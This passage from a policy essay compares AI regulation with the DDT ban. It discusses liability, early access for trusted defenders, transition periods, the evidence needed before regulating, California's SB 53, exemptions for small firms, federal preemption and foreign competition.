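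The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, which seems to cover a case like the Hugging Face one. Liability encourages developers to be careful without an official having to predict each danger, but it works badly if the damage is more than the company can pay for.

### Exemptions and time to switch

EPA's order kept DDT available for disease control, which prevented some of the harm a complete ban might have done. The closest counterpart for AI is early access for defenders. Under the executive order, developers and the government can together choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive a model before others do. In principle, these partners can then find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The June stop had no such exemption for foreign defenders.

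Exemptions tend to grow, as the "health" uses of DDT did before EPA limited them to officials. The definition of "trusted partner" could become just as loose, and companies might compete for the status because it gives them a better model sooner. A partner given access for one purpose could also misuse the model, which is a good reason to log how partners use it.

Farmers had six and a half months to prepare for the end of DDT. Most users of an AI model need less time, since they can often move to a competitor's model within days. A hospital that has built a system around one model may need longer. Anthropic's customers got almost no notice in June. Such short notice may be unavoidable in an emergency but is hard to justify otherwise.

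The transition periods in AI law mostly give time to companies and regulators. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost at once. At the rates of progress the AI Security Institute has estimated, the hacking tasks models can complete would become about 5 to 14 times as long in that time. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is probably necessary because a new agency has to hire people and write standards, but simple duties such as reporting incidents could start sooner.

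### How much evidence should a rule require?

Disagreements about these tools are often about how much evidence a government needs before using them. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that if governments pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard". They also proposed four steps, including research on the marginal risk of AI and a plan for which policies to adopt under which conditions.

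Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make it harder to get any. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

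They list 15 such rules, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protections and documentation of how to shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety. The state laws have since added several.

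A reporting rule can be worth adopting before a ban is. In the earlier invented example, a warning had a 5 percent chance of being true, and a ban that cost 10 to prevent harm of 100 lost 5 on average. If a reporting rule revealed in time whether the danger was real, the regulator would ban only when it was, and would gain 90 in those cases, or 4.5 on average. The rule is therefore worth adopting if it costs less than 4.5. If officials acted on only half of the true reports, it would be worth only 2.25. The Department of Agriculture received plenty of information about DDT but was slow to act on it.

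The two positions are closer than they appear. Bommasani and his co-authors set their high standard only for highly committal policies, and they also supported a registry and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues reply that the article gives no guidance on what regulators should do about either measure, and that its four steps are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have completed them. They add that five of the seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. Undisclosed ties are a reason to read the article critically, but they do not make its argument wrong.

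Casper and colleagues' examples of delay (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change) have the same selection bias as the DDT case, because the warning was true in every case.

California tried a compromise after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Newsom said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), counted simulations, adversarial testing and historical cases as evidence, as well as observed harm. It also recommended "trust but verify", under which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check what they disclose. State senator Scott Wiener then rewrote his bill, SB 53, to draw on the report's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill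 Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

Under this broader standard, evidence like the feeding trials and museum eggshells in the DDT case would count. A regulator could also rely on a test like Zero Energy before a real company has suffered the attack.

So far, the "trust" part of California's approach is stronger than the "verify" part. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but they want the state to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The DDT case supports their recommendations, since the main evidence of harm did not come from manufacturers.

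*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) proposes acting on "minimum viable evidence", with a lower threshold for companies that do not share what they know. This is reasonable up to a point, because a lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety when a company can hide bad results. It also gives companies a reason to share their data. But a lower threshold will lead to more false alarms, and some companies withhold data for legitimate reasons, such as their users' privacy. The lower threshold is therefore easier to justify for temporary or inexpensive measures than for a permanent ban.

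### Small firms, old rules and foreign rivals

Paperwork that a large company can easily handle could be a serious burden for a small one. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are much lighter than bans and that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms. The state laws apply some duties only to developers above a certain revenue, and the Great American AI Act would have covered only those with more than $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small company that publishes the weights of a capable model could do more harm than a large one that keeps its model private. It would make sense to apply a few basic duties, such as reporting incidents, to everyone who develops a frontier model.

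Some critics fear that rules will outlast the reasons for them. Bommasani and colleagues agree that early choices are hard to reverse, and want governments to revise their thresholds as the technology changes. An expiry date would force a review, but companies could stall until the rule expired. Some critics also fear that disclosure will lead step by step to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that any later rules would come from lawmakers persuaded by the evidence. That is fair if the evidence is sound, but a frightening and unusual incident could also persuade them.

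Weak rules can last too long as well. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years. The first version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower but would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. If the federal rules had proved inadequate, no state could have passed stronger ones in those areas. The bill's latest version would allow stronger state laws.

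The last objection is that American rules will help foreign competitors. This objection is weak against process rules, because reports and registration slow a developer down only slightly. According to Casper and colleagues, China already required developers to register their models in early 2025, when the United States did not.

The objection is stronger against bans. The United States could protect its birds by ending DDT use on its own farms, even while its factories kept exporting it. But an attacker can use a foreign AI model against an American company from anywhere. If foreign developers publish a similar model six to ten months later, an American ban mainly delays the danger by that long. The delay could still be very valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.
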